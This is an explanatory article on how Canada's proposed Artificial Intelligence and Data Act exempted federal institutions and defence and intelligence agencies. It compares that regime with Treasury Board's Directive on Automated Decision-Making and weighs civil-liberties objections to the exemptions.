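# How Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act excluded federal institutions and national security agencies

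## What the Act proposed and whom it left out

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the design, development and use of artificial intelligence. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of a larger bill, C-27, which Parliament never passed. AIDA would have required companies to control the risks of their more consequential AI systems or face large fines. It would not have applied to the federal government, or to anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

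C-27 was mostly a privacy bill. Part 1 would have replaced the federal privacy rules for companies, which Parliament adopted in 2000, and Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) traces both parts to an earlier bill, C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA had no earlier version. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, argued in a November 2022 speech that the House had never dealt with AI before and that members should vote on AIDA separately (reproduced in openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022).

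On 24 April 2023 the bill passed two House votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, at second reading, the stage at which members approve a bill in principle. It then went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee). The official record, the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), lists 34 committee meetings between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024 but no report back to the House. In December 2024 Masse (2024) moved that the committee have the power to split the bill, so that the privacy parts could form a separate bill. On 6 January 2025 the session ended by prorogation, which ends unfinished government bills. The government returned to private-sector privacy on 15 June 2026 with Bill C-36, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), whose title names no AI statute.

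### What companies would have had to do

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined an AI system broadly, as any technology that works at least partly on its own, processes data about human activities, and uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. Its duties applied to anyone who designed, developed, made available or managed such a system "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce".

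Everyone in that position would have had to work out whether the system was a high-impact one (section 7). Most of the other duties depended on the answer, yet the bill gave no criteria and left them to later regulations. For a high-impact system, the person responsible would have had to:

- set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (section 8);
- monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked (section 9);
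- keep records of the measures and of the reasons for the high-impact assessment (section 10);
- publish a plain-language description of the system, if they offered it to others or ran it (section 11);
- notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm (section 12).

Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant, roughly, output that without justification treats someone worse because of race, sex, or another ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. Section 6 set a separate duty for companies that handled anonymized data for AI work.

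A minister, by default the Minister of Industry, would have enforced the Act. The minister could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, and order the company to fix what the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or offering it. The bill also allowed for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would have been a senior official in the minister's own department with only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

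The Act proposed two tiers of penalties, in addition to administrative fines whose amounts cabinet would have set later. A company that breached any of the duties in sections 6 to 12 could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted on indictment, the more serious form of Canadian criminal procedure. On summary conviction, the maximum was $5 million or 2%.

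Part 2 of AIDA added a few general offences with heavier penalties. It made it an offence to build or use an AI system with personal information that the person knew or believed came from a crime. It was also an offence to make a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. A company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could be imprisoned for up to five years less a day.

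The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) allowed at least two years after passage for consultation and drafting regulations, so the Act would take effect no sooner than 2025. It also listed examples of systems that interested the government, several of which governments use themselves: tools that screen people for jobs or services, biometric identification, online recommendation systems, and systems critical to health and safety.

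### Why it was a law for the private sector

AIDA's purposes under section 4 were to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements across Canada, and to prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm.

The wording reflects Canada's constitution, which divides the power to make laws between Parliament and the provinces. The provinces hold most of the authority over contracts, property and local business. Parliament has no general power over technology or AI, but it does have power over criminal law and over trade that crosses provincial or national borders, and AIDA's two purposes correspond to those powers. McInnes Cooper (2025), a law firm, still considered AIDA open to constitutional challenge. It argued, for example, that the federal government has no jurisdiction over a computer science professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university.

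Part 1 of AIDA, which contained all the duties just described, was headed "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Private Sector". Charland and colleagues write that the Act was limited to the private sector, as part of trade and commerce, and "thus" did not apply to government institutions. Federal privacy law already had the same split, with one statute for government institutions and another for businesses.

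The trade purpose explains only part of the exclusion. A department that decides benefit claims is not trading, so duties tied to trade would mostly not have applied to it anyway. But Parliament does not need the trade power to regulate federal departments. The Privacy Act, from which AIDA took its definition, already binds them. Some of the bodies that AIDA excluded also trade across provincial borders. Canada Post, a Crown corporation, carries parcels between provinces for money, in competition with private couriers. On the trade rationale alone, its AI systems should have been covered. Excluding federal institutions was a policy choice that the constitution permitted but did not require.

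### Section 3, clause by clause

The exclusions sit in section 3, under the heading "Non-application". It has three subsections.

**Subsection 3(1)** provides that the Act "does not apply with respect to a government institution", and takes the meaning of that term from section 3 of the Privacy Act. This is the institutional exclusion, and it depends on what kind of body is involved. The Government of Canada's *Privacy Act* (1985) defines a government institution in two limbs:

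- a federal department or ministry of state, or another federal body or office, that appears in the schedule to the Privacy Act;
- a parent Crown corporation, meaning broadly a company that the federal Crown owns outright and directly, together with any subsidiary that such a corporation wholly owns.

The first part of the definition covers listed bodies, while the second depends on ownership and requires no listing. The Privacy Act also treats the Canadian Race Relations Foundation and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board as parent Crown corporations. Provincial departments, municipalities, municipal police forces and private contractors fall outside the definition, so subsection 3(1) did not exempt them.

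The exclusion applied to "this Act", and so to all of AIDA. It exempted government institutions from both the duties in Part 1 and the general offences in Part 2. The trade wording in Part 1 already left most of these institutions out, but Part 2 had no such wording.

**Subsection 3(2)** is the security exclusion, and it works differently. It covers any "product, service or activity that is under the direction or control of" certain office-holders. The first three are:

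- the Minister of National Defence, who is responsible for the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces;
- the Director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats to Canada's security such as espionage, foreign interference and terrorism, and advises the government on them;
- the Chief of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign intelligence from electronic communications, defends federal networks and can carry out cyber operations abroad.

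The department, CSIS and CSE are government institutions, so subsection 3(1) already excluded them as organisations. Subsection 3(2) must therefore have been meant to do something more, and the natural reading is that it also excluded the things they direct, including things that a private company supplies or runs. How far this exclusion extended depends on the meaning of "direction or control", which AIDA did not define.

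The subsection also applied regardless of purpose. A product under the minister's control was exempt whether it guided weapons or sorted job applications. People call the subsection the national security exclusion, which is fair given the three offices it names, but the words "national security" do not appear in it.

Paragraph 3(2)(d) extended the list to any other person "responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency" whom regulations prescribe. Subsection 3(3) gave the power to make those regulations to the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet. Cabinet could have used it for the Commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, whose force does national security work but whose office is not among the three listed. But the wording did not limit cabinet to security bodies, so it could also have prescribed the head of a tax agency or a provincial health minister.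 Each addition would have exempted every product, service and activity under that person's direction or control from the Act, without a vote in Parliament. The bill died before cabinet prescribed anyone, so it is unknown how sparingly cabinet would have used the power.

### The amendments of November 2023

The minister did not propose changing section 3 when he sent the industry committee the full text of the government's amendments to AIDA, with an explanatory guide, on 28 November 2023 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The amendments would have rewritten the definition of an AI system, split the duties according to a company's role in developing or running a system, added rules for general-purpose systems, and moved investigative powers from the minister to the Commissioner.

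They also put a list of seven classes of high-impact use into the bill itself. Two were plainly public-sector uses: helping a court or administrative body decide someone's case, and helping police and other peace officers enforce the law.

No motion in the package changed section 3. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the amendments into the original text, and section 3 remains word for word as the minister introduced it, including cabinet's power to exempt whole portfolios. That power looks odder beside the amendments, which would have let cabinet add or remove classes of high-impact use only after considering four factors, including the severity of the possible harm and whether another law already dealt with the use adequately. Section 3 listed no factors for cabinet to consider before granting an exemption.

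The guide acknowledged calls to regulate the government's own use of AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada replied that government institutions have stricter human rights obligations than companies under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individuals against the state. It added that they also follow Treasury Board's internal rules, chiefly the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The department also pointed out that private companies build and manage many of the systems that governments use for sensitive work. It wrote that AIDA would still have applied to those companies where they made a high-impact system available across provincial or national borders for use by police, courts or health authorities.

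## How to tell whether a government AI system fell under the Act

AIDA placed its duties on people and organisations, not on AI systems. A company could owe duties for a system while the federal department that used it owed none, so it rarely helps to ask whether "the system" was covered. It is better to ask what each party owed, which takes up to four steps:

1. Is the party a government institution? If so, it owed nothing under the Act.
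2. If not, was the product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Director of CSIS, the Chief of CSE, or an official whom cabinet had added by regulation? If so, nobody owed anything for it.
3. Did the party supply or run the system in the course of international or interprovincial trade? If not, it had no duties under Part 1.
4. Was it a high-impact system? If not, most of the Part 1 duties fell away.

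The two exclusions come first because either one made the whole Act inapplicable, while the trade and high-impact tests limited only Part 1. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, treats the Part 2 offences as tied to trade too, but the Library of Parliament's summary of them includes no such condition. The bill died before any court could interpret it, so several answers below are inferences from its wording.

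### Applying the tests

The first test is usually to look the body up in the schedule to the Government of Canada's Privacy Act. The schedule lists the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is the federal police force, the Department of Employment and Social Development, the Canada Border Services Agency and the Immigration and Refugee Board. AIDA would have imposed no obligations on any of them. Subsection 3(2) does not name the RCMP's Commissioner, as it does the heads of the defence and intelligence bodies, so the Act exempted the force but not the products that companies supplied to it.

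Subsection 3(1) probably did not exempt suppliers that sold to government institutions. A supplier might have argued that it did, because under the subsection the Act does not apply "with respect to" a government institution, which is looser than "to", and a sale to the RCMP is arguably a matter with respect to the RCMP. But if subsection 3(1) already exempted every such supplier, the three offices named in subsection 3(2) would hardly have needed a separate exclusion. Scassa also concludes that duties could fall on the supplier and not on the institution that buys the system, though she says "presumably".

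For the trade test, Scassa suggests asking whether the organisation is for-profit and whether it has customers in Canada outside the province or country where it is headquartered. If both are true, the Act presumably covered its AI work in Canada. She was writing about the original bill, which regulated design and development as well as supply. The government's November 2023 amendments would have added section 5.1, which covered only systems and models "made available" in the course of such trade, and the running of systems "used" in the course of it. The test would then have depended on the particular deal rather than the company. A national company that built a system for a single customer in its own province would presumably have met Scassa's test but might have failed the new one.

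Only the amendments make it possible to tell whether a system was high-impact, because they list the classes. Under them, a system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a listed class. A supplier could not have avoided this classification by showing that most customers used the product for something else.

### The supplier route

The government relied on this structure when it answered calls to regulate its own use of AI. In the guide to its amendments, Annex B of the minister's letter of 28 November 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada pointed to the duties of companies that sell high-impact systems to public bodies. The department wanted suppliers to manage the risks before a sale, and public bodies to receive the information they needed to use a system properly. Three of the seven proposed classes matter most here:

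- Class 6 covered use by a court or administrative body in deciding about an individual who is a party to proceedings before it. Annex B gives the example of systems that assess the risk that someone will reoffend.
- Class 7 covered use to help a peace officer carry out law enforcement powers, duties and functions.
- Class 3 covered the use of biometric information, such as face images, to identify a person or to assess behaviour or state of mind. It left out cases where people consent to a check that they are who they claim to be. The class applied whoever the customer was.

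Before first making such a system available, the supplier would have had to assess the harm the system could do in its intended and foreseeable uses, take measures against harm and bias, and test whether those measures worked. The system would also have needed features that let humans oversee it, and would have had to perform reliably even in unusual conditions. The supplier would have had to write an operating manual, give it to whoever ran the system, and keep records of all this.

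AIDA set separate duties for whoever managed the system's operations. That party had to test the safeguards in use, keep humans overseeing the system, give users a way to report problems and publish a plain-language description. If it had reason to suspect serious harm, it had to investigate, and if the harm was real, it had to stop the system and report to the Commissioner. No one had these duties when a federal institution ran the system itself. For example, a company would have tested a policing tool before selling it to the RCMP, but AIDA would not have required anyone to check how the tool performed once officers were using it.

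The amendments also weakened public disclosure for such systems, as Austin and colleagues' merged text shows. The original section 11 required a company that offered a high-impact system to post a plain-language description of it online. The amended section required this only of the operator, while the supplier had to give a manual to the operator but not to the public. This suggests that if the RCMP bought a system and ran it itself, nobody would have had to publish anything about it unless a regulation or ministerial order required it.

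It is less clear whether AIDA would have covered a system that a company ran on behalf of the police. In Annex B, the government assumed that AIDA would cover systems that private companies manage for public bodies. But section 5.1 applied to running a system only if someone used that system in the course of trade, and an officer looking for a suspect is not trading. The government's assumption holds only if the company's paid hosting service counts as the trade.

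### When a product is under an agency's "direction or control"

The security exclusion prevented the Act from applying through suppliers to defence, CSIS and CSE, but only for things under the "direction or control" of the person in charge. Software that a contractor writes to CSIS's specification, and that CSIS runs on its own network, clearly qualifies for the exclusion. It is harder to tell whether an off-the-shelf product qualifies when an agency licenses it on the same terms as any other customer.

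*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) reads the exclusion broadly, as covering any system "used by" these bodies. Scassa likewise writes that it would prevent governance of AI systems that these bodies used to recruit or manage employees. On this reading, a system would be excluded even if one of these bodies only had an ordinary subscription to it.

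The wording better supports a narrower reading, though this too is an inference. AIDA repeatedly refers to "use" and "making available for use", but subsection 3(2) contains neither phrase. Its phrase "direction or control" suggests power over how someone builds or runs the product, which a customer with a standard licence mostly lacks. The agency would control its own copy and settings, but not the product the company sells to everyone. On this reading, the company would have owed its usual duties before sale, and only the agency's own operation of the system would have been exempt. A hosted service is harder to classify, because the company runs it but may do so on the agency's instructions.

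National Defence has used two AI-driven hiring services, according to Tessono and colleagues, and hiring was the first of the proposed high-impact classes. Under the broad reading, the companies would have had no duties for what they supplied to the department, while under the narrow one they would have had to assess and test their products for bias first. The choice of reading would have made little difference to a company that also sold the same product to ordinary employers, because it would have had those duties for those sales anyway. It would have mattered most to companies whose only customers were security bodies.

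### How far cabinet could have widened the list

Cabinet could have changed many of these answers by prescribing more officials, but only officials responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency. That seems to leave out mayors and municipal police chiefs. The exclusion would still have covered only what the prescribed official directed or controlled.

A court might have added a third limit by reading "any other person" to mean only officials who deal with defence or intelligence, as the three named offices all do. But the paragraph expressly includes provincial departments, and no province has an army or a foreign intelligence agency, so the argument for that reading is not strong. Scassa expected the list to grow.

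Cabinet could prescribe only people, not particular products or purposes, so it had no evident way to exempt the RCMP's counter-terrorism tools without also exempting the force's payroll software.

### Five cases

The following cases use the amended text and assume that cabinet had prescribed nobody.

A company in British Columbia sells a city police force in Ontario a tool that picks out likely suspects. The company owes all the supplier's duties because it is not a government institution, no office-holder named in subsection 3(2) controls the product, the sale crosses a provincial border, and the use falls in class 7.

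The city force is not a government institution either, so section 3 does not exempt it. It would probably have had no Part 1 duties anyway, because it does not use the tool in trade. Scassa also thinks that a federal law cannot constitutionally regulate provincial governments or their in-house activities, and the same objection would probably apply to a city's police. The Part 2 offences might still have applied to the force. The company would also have had no Part 1 duties if it and all its customers were in Ontario.

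Clearview AI is an American company whose software matches a photograph of a face against images gathered from the internet. The RCMP used the software, which Tessono and colleagues say was unlawful. AIDA would have placed no duties on the RCMP, and the Part 2 offences could not have applied to it.

Clearview itself would have been subject to the Act because it supplied a Canadian police force from abroad, which is international trade, and its product fell in both class 3 and class 7. It would have had the supplier's duties, although a product already on the market had until a date set by regulation to comply. If Clearview ran the searches on its own servers, it might also have had the operator's duties, although it is unclear whether police use counts as trade.

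Tessono and colleagues point out that AIDA's prohibitions did not cover facial recognition, so companies such as Clearview could have gone on selling it. The closest offence was in section 38, which dealt with personal information obtained through a crime. Not every breach of privacy law is an offence, so a prosecutor would probably have needed to prove more than Clearview's unlawful collection of the images.

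If a contractor wrote software to CSIS's specification to sort intercepted messages, neither of them would have had duties under AIDA for that software. CSIS would have been exempt as a government institution. The contractor would not have had to assess, test or document the software for AIDA's purposes, because the product would have been under the direction or control of CSIS's Director. That exemption covered the product, not the company, so the contractor would still have had duties for anything it sold to other customers.

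Two years later, the contractor offers the same software to companies that want to screen employees' messages and decide whom to dismiss. Subsection 3(2) exempts a product that "is" under an office-holder's direction or control, which implies that the exemption ends for versions CSIS no longer directs or controls. Decisions about dismissal fall in class 1, so the contractor must meet the supplier's duties before it sells the software across a provincial or national border. CSIS still has no duties under the Act for its own copy.

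The contractor might object that the supplier's duties applied before a system became available in trade "for the first time", and that this happened when it delivered the tool to CSIS. That objection would probably fail because the Act did not apply to that delivery. Annex B also states that each party must meet its obligations even if AIDA did not cover an earlier stage. The contractor would have a better argument if CSIS had kept a contractual veto over changes or sales, because the product might then have remained under the Director's control.

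If Employment and Social Development writes its own software to decide benefit claims, nobody has any obligations under the Act, however much harm a wrong decision does, because the department is a government institution and there is no supplier. Scassa reaches the same conclusion about federal in-house systems generally.

The use might well have been high-impact if the Act had applied to the system's operator. Class 2 covered decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, and a benefit could count as a service. Class 6 fits less well, because a person who fills in a claim form is not obviously "a party to proceedings".

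If a company had supplied the machine learning model for a government-built system, AIDA would have given the company a shorter list of duties. It would have had to take measures on the data used to develop the model and against biased output, and prepare a model card, which is a document describing the model. AIDA would still have made nobody responsible for the finished system or its decisions. Any AI-specific rules for those decisions had to come from the government's own policies, chiefly Treasury Board's Directive.

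## How to tell whether Treasury Board's Directive applies instead

Benefit software that Employment and Social Development wrote for its own use would come under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Directive is a set of internal rules from Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how federal departments manage themselves. It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

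What matters under the Directive is whether software helps to make a decision about someone. It covers simple rule-based programs that AIDA would probably not have counted as AI, and it leaves out advanced AI that plays no part in such a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five tests, and a system has to pass all of them:

1. A federal department uses the system.
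2. The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
3. The system contributes to an administrative decision.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, meaning that its output affects real people.

In the guide's examples, the Directive applies to a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not to one that directs people to government websites.

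### Where the tests are harder to apply

"Department" here means the bodies listed in Schedules I, I.1 and II of the Financial Administration Act, about 97 institutions. AIDA excluded "government institutions", a term that also covered Crown corporations, so some bodies, such as Canada Post, were outside both sets of rules. However, any Crown corporation may adopt the Directive by signing an agreement with Treasury Board's Secretariat. The Directive also does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because of a clause in its statute, or to agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

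An older system can stay outside the Directive indefinitely if the department only maintains it. Maintenance includes security patches, a move to cloud hosting, and retraining that leaves the analysis much the same. The Directive begins to apply if the department upgrades the analysis, applies the system to a different group of people, or uses it for another service.

An administrative decision is one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's guide include admitting someone to Canada, authorizing a drug for sale, appointing a public servant and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The guide also includes facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny. A department that used a product like Clearview AI's to pick out suspects would therefore have to assess it under the Directive, unless it was a national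 security system.

The Directive protects the Canadian public, people outside Canada and federal employees, who were added later. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which preceded the April 2023 changes, called the omission of internal services a key problem.

The Directive still applies when an officer makes the final decision if software gives the officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the client's file.

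Under the judgment test, the Directive covers software that sorts applications by how complex a machine judges them to be, but not software that sorts them by age and province using rules in legislation. Automated calculations are also excluded, so a program that only does arithmetic could fall outside the Directive even if it miscalculated thousands of payments.

The production test is stricter on departments because even a small pilot counts as production if its results contribute to decisions about real clients. Trials on sample data are excluded.

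### What a department has to do

The department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into production. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. Safeguards reduce the risk score by 15%, but only if they earn at least 80% of their points.

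The deduction for safeguards can change what the department has to do. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it also has 60 points for safeguards, its score falls to 45%, which is Level II. Level II systems may decide cases without a human.

The department answers the questions itself. Where it does not know an answer, its instructions are to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for what it cannot show. But on questions about risk, a department that knows little about its software, perhaps because a supplier built it, can end up with a lower rating than one that knows more.

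The April 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these requirements for each level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
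| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

The department must publish the peer review or a plain summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. CSE is one of the bodies that can supply experts for Level IV.

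The explanation a department must give also depends on the level. At the lowest level, the department publishes a general account of how the system reaches common results. At higher levels, it must give an individual explanation to anyone it refuses a benefit or service, covering the system's role, the data the system used and the main factors behind the decision.

At every level, the department must also test the data and the model for bias before launch, monitor outcomes afterwards, consult its lawyers and publish information on how well the system works. It must tell people about any existing ways to challenge a decision, but this duty gives them no new right of appeal.

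Treasury Board last revised the Directive in June 2025. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a piece from a technology vendor, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025. If that is right, the transition period is over. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance on the questionnaire keeps the four levels, and peer review and human involvement still depend on them.

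The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft from November 2024, contains the main changes. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct problems. They would have to test for accuracy and human rights infringements as well as bias. Recourse would have to be timely, effective and easy to use. The draft also dropped the duty to release government-owned custom source code.

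The draft would also require a senior official to approve a summary of how the system met the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. Treasury Board probably adopted this in some form, because the October 2025 guidance refers to a reporting requirement numbered 6.5.2. The draft used that number for the summary, and the 2023 text had no requirement 6.5.2. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a post by the advertising trade body IAB Canada from the week of the update, also lists monitoring for human rights effects among the Directive's main elements.

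### How the Directive compares with a statute

The Directive relies on the government to discipline itself, whereas AIDA would have let a minister order audits and the courts impose fines. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance, and under the 2023 text Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that it considered appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allowed. The Directive has no fines like AIDA's, and fining a department would only move public money around.

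The November 2024 draft of the Directive deleted the section on consequences. Treasury Board would have kept its powers, which come from a statute, but the Directive would no longer have contained any sanctions.

A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask for an exception. It explains why, gets approval from the assistant deputy minister in charge of the project and from its own chief information officer, and sends the request to an internal body, the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The Government of Canada's guide mentions no duty to publish the request or the answer. By contrast, cabinet would have needed a regulation to widen AIDA's security exclusion.

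The sharpest difference is that AIDA would have bound suppliers directly, regardless of what their customers asked for, while the Directive binds only the department. The department therefore has to get what it needs through the contract. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, a department that licenses proprietary software must obtain every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine it. If a supplier refuses those terms, the department can negotiate, seek an exception or buy something else, but the Directive gives it no power over the company.

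For most departments, the two sets of rules would have operated together. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to test it under AIDA before the sale, and the department buying it would have had to assess it under the Directive before using it. Defence and intelligence work could have fallen under neither.

### The gap for defence and security

The Directive covers the Department of National Defence, which Schedule I lists, but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which fall outside the statutory definition of a department. AIDA exempted both, because it excluded everything under the defence minister's direction or control. An AI tool the department bought to shortlist civilian job applicants would therefore be exempt from AIDA but not from the Directive. Neither would apply if the Armed Forces used the same tool to shortlist recruits.

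A second exclusion covers national security systems in any department. Section 6.3 of the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy to which the Directive belongs, exempts them from the Directive. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) had its own clause excluding them. That clause was gone by 2023, but the policy's exclusion has the same effect.

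The Government of Canada's guide describes national security systems as a broad category, with various security goals and different levels of risk and secrecy. The Directive's exclusion therefore depends on what a system is for, whereas AIDA's depended on who controlled it. CSIS's payroll software would have been exempt from AIDA but is probably not a national security system. A tool that the immigration department uses to look for security threats might well be a national security system, although AIDA's list includes no immigration official.

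The government still advises departments to follow the Directive when they use national security systems for administrative decisions, except where meeting a requirement could reasonably be expected to injure national security. For example, a department might withhold some details from the public but still test for bias and monitor results. It may even be able to publish the impact assessment, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. This is only guidance, so a department that ignores it has not broken the Directive. The government says its approach to these systems is still evolving.

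The guide does not mention CSIS or CSE. The Directive binds them only if the Financial Administration Act's schedules list them. In that case, it covers their ordinary administrative software, including tools for hiring staff, but not their national security systems.

Much intelligence work would fall outside the Directive even without a security exclusion, because it involves no administrative decision. Translating an intercepted message does not decide anyone's rights, though someone may later act on the translation. A tool that helped decide whether to grant someone a security clearance would be much closer to what the Directive covers.

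### What else constrains the security agencies

Communications Security Establishment Canada's (CSE's) published AI strategy gives some idea of what these exclusions cover. CSE uses AI to help linguists translate foreign signals intelligence from hundreds of languages into English and French, and to find threats to government networks and critical infrastructure. Its data scientists built a tool that detects malware nobody has seen before and quarantines it. If commercial antivirus software later flags the same file, CSE knows its tool was right and can adjust the model.

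None of these uses is obviously an administrative decision. CSE also chose which uses to disclose, so they are weak evidence about the ones it hasn't disclosed.

The agency promises rigorous testing, gradual adoption and trained people who stay involved in the work. These are the agency's commitments about its own conduct, and the strategy's main text sets no penalty for breaking them.

CSE also writes that it has traditionally analysed large datasets with special tools, often its own, but can now use more off-the-shelf products. That makes the unsettled meaning of "direction or control" in AIDA more important. The problems CSE expects include vendors adding AI to their products without the agency vetting it, and companies disclosing too little about how they trained their models. AIDA's duties on suppliers might have helped with the second problem, but only if the security exclusion did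 not cover off-the-shelf products.

Three outside bodies watch CSE's work. NSIRA and the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians review it, and the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent quasi-judicial official, oversees parts of its foreign intelligence and cyber security activities. Because their remits cover intelligence activities in general, they can examine an AI system as part of an operation, but none of them administers AI requirements like the Directive's.

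NSIRA has the widest view of the government's security work. It can see any information a department under review holds, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences. On 27 October 2025 its chair, Marie Deschamps, told the prime minister and twelve other ministers that it had begun a review of AI in national security and intelligence. According to the notification letter for NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), the agency will examine how departments define, use and govern AI, and may inspect some systems itself.

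Copies of the letter went to the heads of CSIS, CSE and the RCMP, and also to the Chief of the Defence Staff and the Commissioner of the Canada Revenue Agency, whose organisations are outside the Directive. NSIRA intends to use the review as a baseline for later ones and to find gaps that need more attention. The letter gives no date for the review's findings.

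## How to judge the objections and the proposals to extend the Act

NSIRA reviews security agencies, not the companies that supply them. AIDA could have regulated those companies, but subsection 3(2) exempted what they supplied under the agencies' direction or control. The most detailed objection is in the *Brief on Bill C-27*, which the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) sent to the industry committee on 22 September 2023. ICLMG is a coalition of 45 Canadian organisations, formed in 2002 after Canada adopted its first Anti-terrorism Act.

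### The case against the exclusions

ICLMG wrote that the RCMP, the border agency, CSIS and CSE had been open about their interest in AI for uses such as facial recognition and surveillance, but had not revealed exactly how they used it or what they did to limit harm. The coalition thought AIDA could close part of this gap by regulating the private technology that these agencies use.

Tim McSorley, ICLMG's national coordinator, made the same case to the committee on 2 November 2023 (International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, *ICLMG denounces Bill C-27 national security exemptions at parliamentary hearing*). He said that companies could build tools for security agencies without assessing them for harm or bias (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

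He was right about that, at least for tools under the agencies' direction or control. But he went too far when he said that such systems would face "absolutely no independent regulation or oversight", because NSIRA could still examine how an agency used a tool. There was no check before the agency started using it. The check in AIDA would not have been independent, because the supplier would have assessed its own product under a Commissioner who worked for the industry department. ICLMG therefore also asked for a Commissioner who answered to Parliament.

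McSorley also asked what would happen if someone leaked or stole the technology, or sold it outside Canada. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because a thief would get a tool that nobody had been required to test, although testing for bias doesn't make software harder to steal. The resale argument is weaker, because a Canadian company that sells abroad is engaged in international trade, so AIDA would presumably have applied once the agency no longer controlled the version on sale.

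ICLMG's complaint that the list of exempt officials was open-ended is harder to answer, because it follows directly from the wording. The Assembly of First Nations, the national organisation that represents First Nations chiefs, called the exclusion "chilling" in its brief *Bill C-27* (2023) and asked whether cabinet might also exempt the RCMP, provincial police forces, the border agency or the department responsible for relations with Indigenous peoples.

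Cabinet probably could have added the heads of all of them, which would have extended the exemption to their suppliers' products. The Assembly of First Nations did not trust cabinet with this power, and cited as reasons the army's deployment against Mohawk protesters at Kanesatake, the RCMP's removal of children to residential schools, and surveillance of First Nations under Stephen Harper's government. These examples show why a promise of restraint would not have satisfied everyone, though they don't show how cabinet would have used paragraph 3(2)(d).

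Dan Albas, a Conservative MP, also raised the objection. In a speech to the House on 28 November 2022, reproduced by openparliament.ca, he said that the government was holding companies accountable for serious harm while giving itself "the ultimate loophole", and that the minister could exempt any federal or provincial body. The power formally belonged to cabinet, but he was right about its scope.

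The practical effect of subsection 3(2) depended on how much AI the agencies bought. If they wrote all their own software, the institutional exclusion would already have covered nearly everything. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that security institutions often use privately acquired AI in their work (openparliament.ca). CSE's published strategy supports his claim, as it describes a growing choice of off-the-shelf products.

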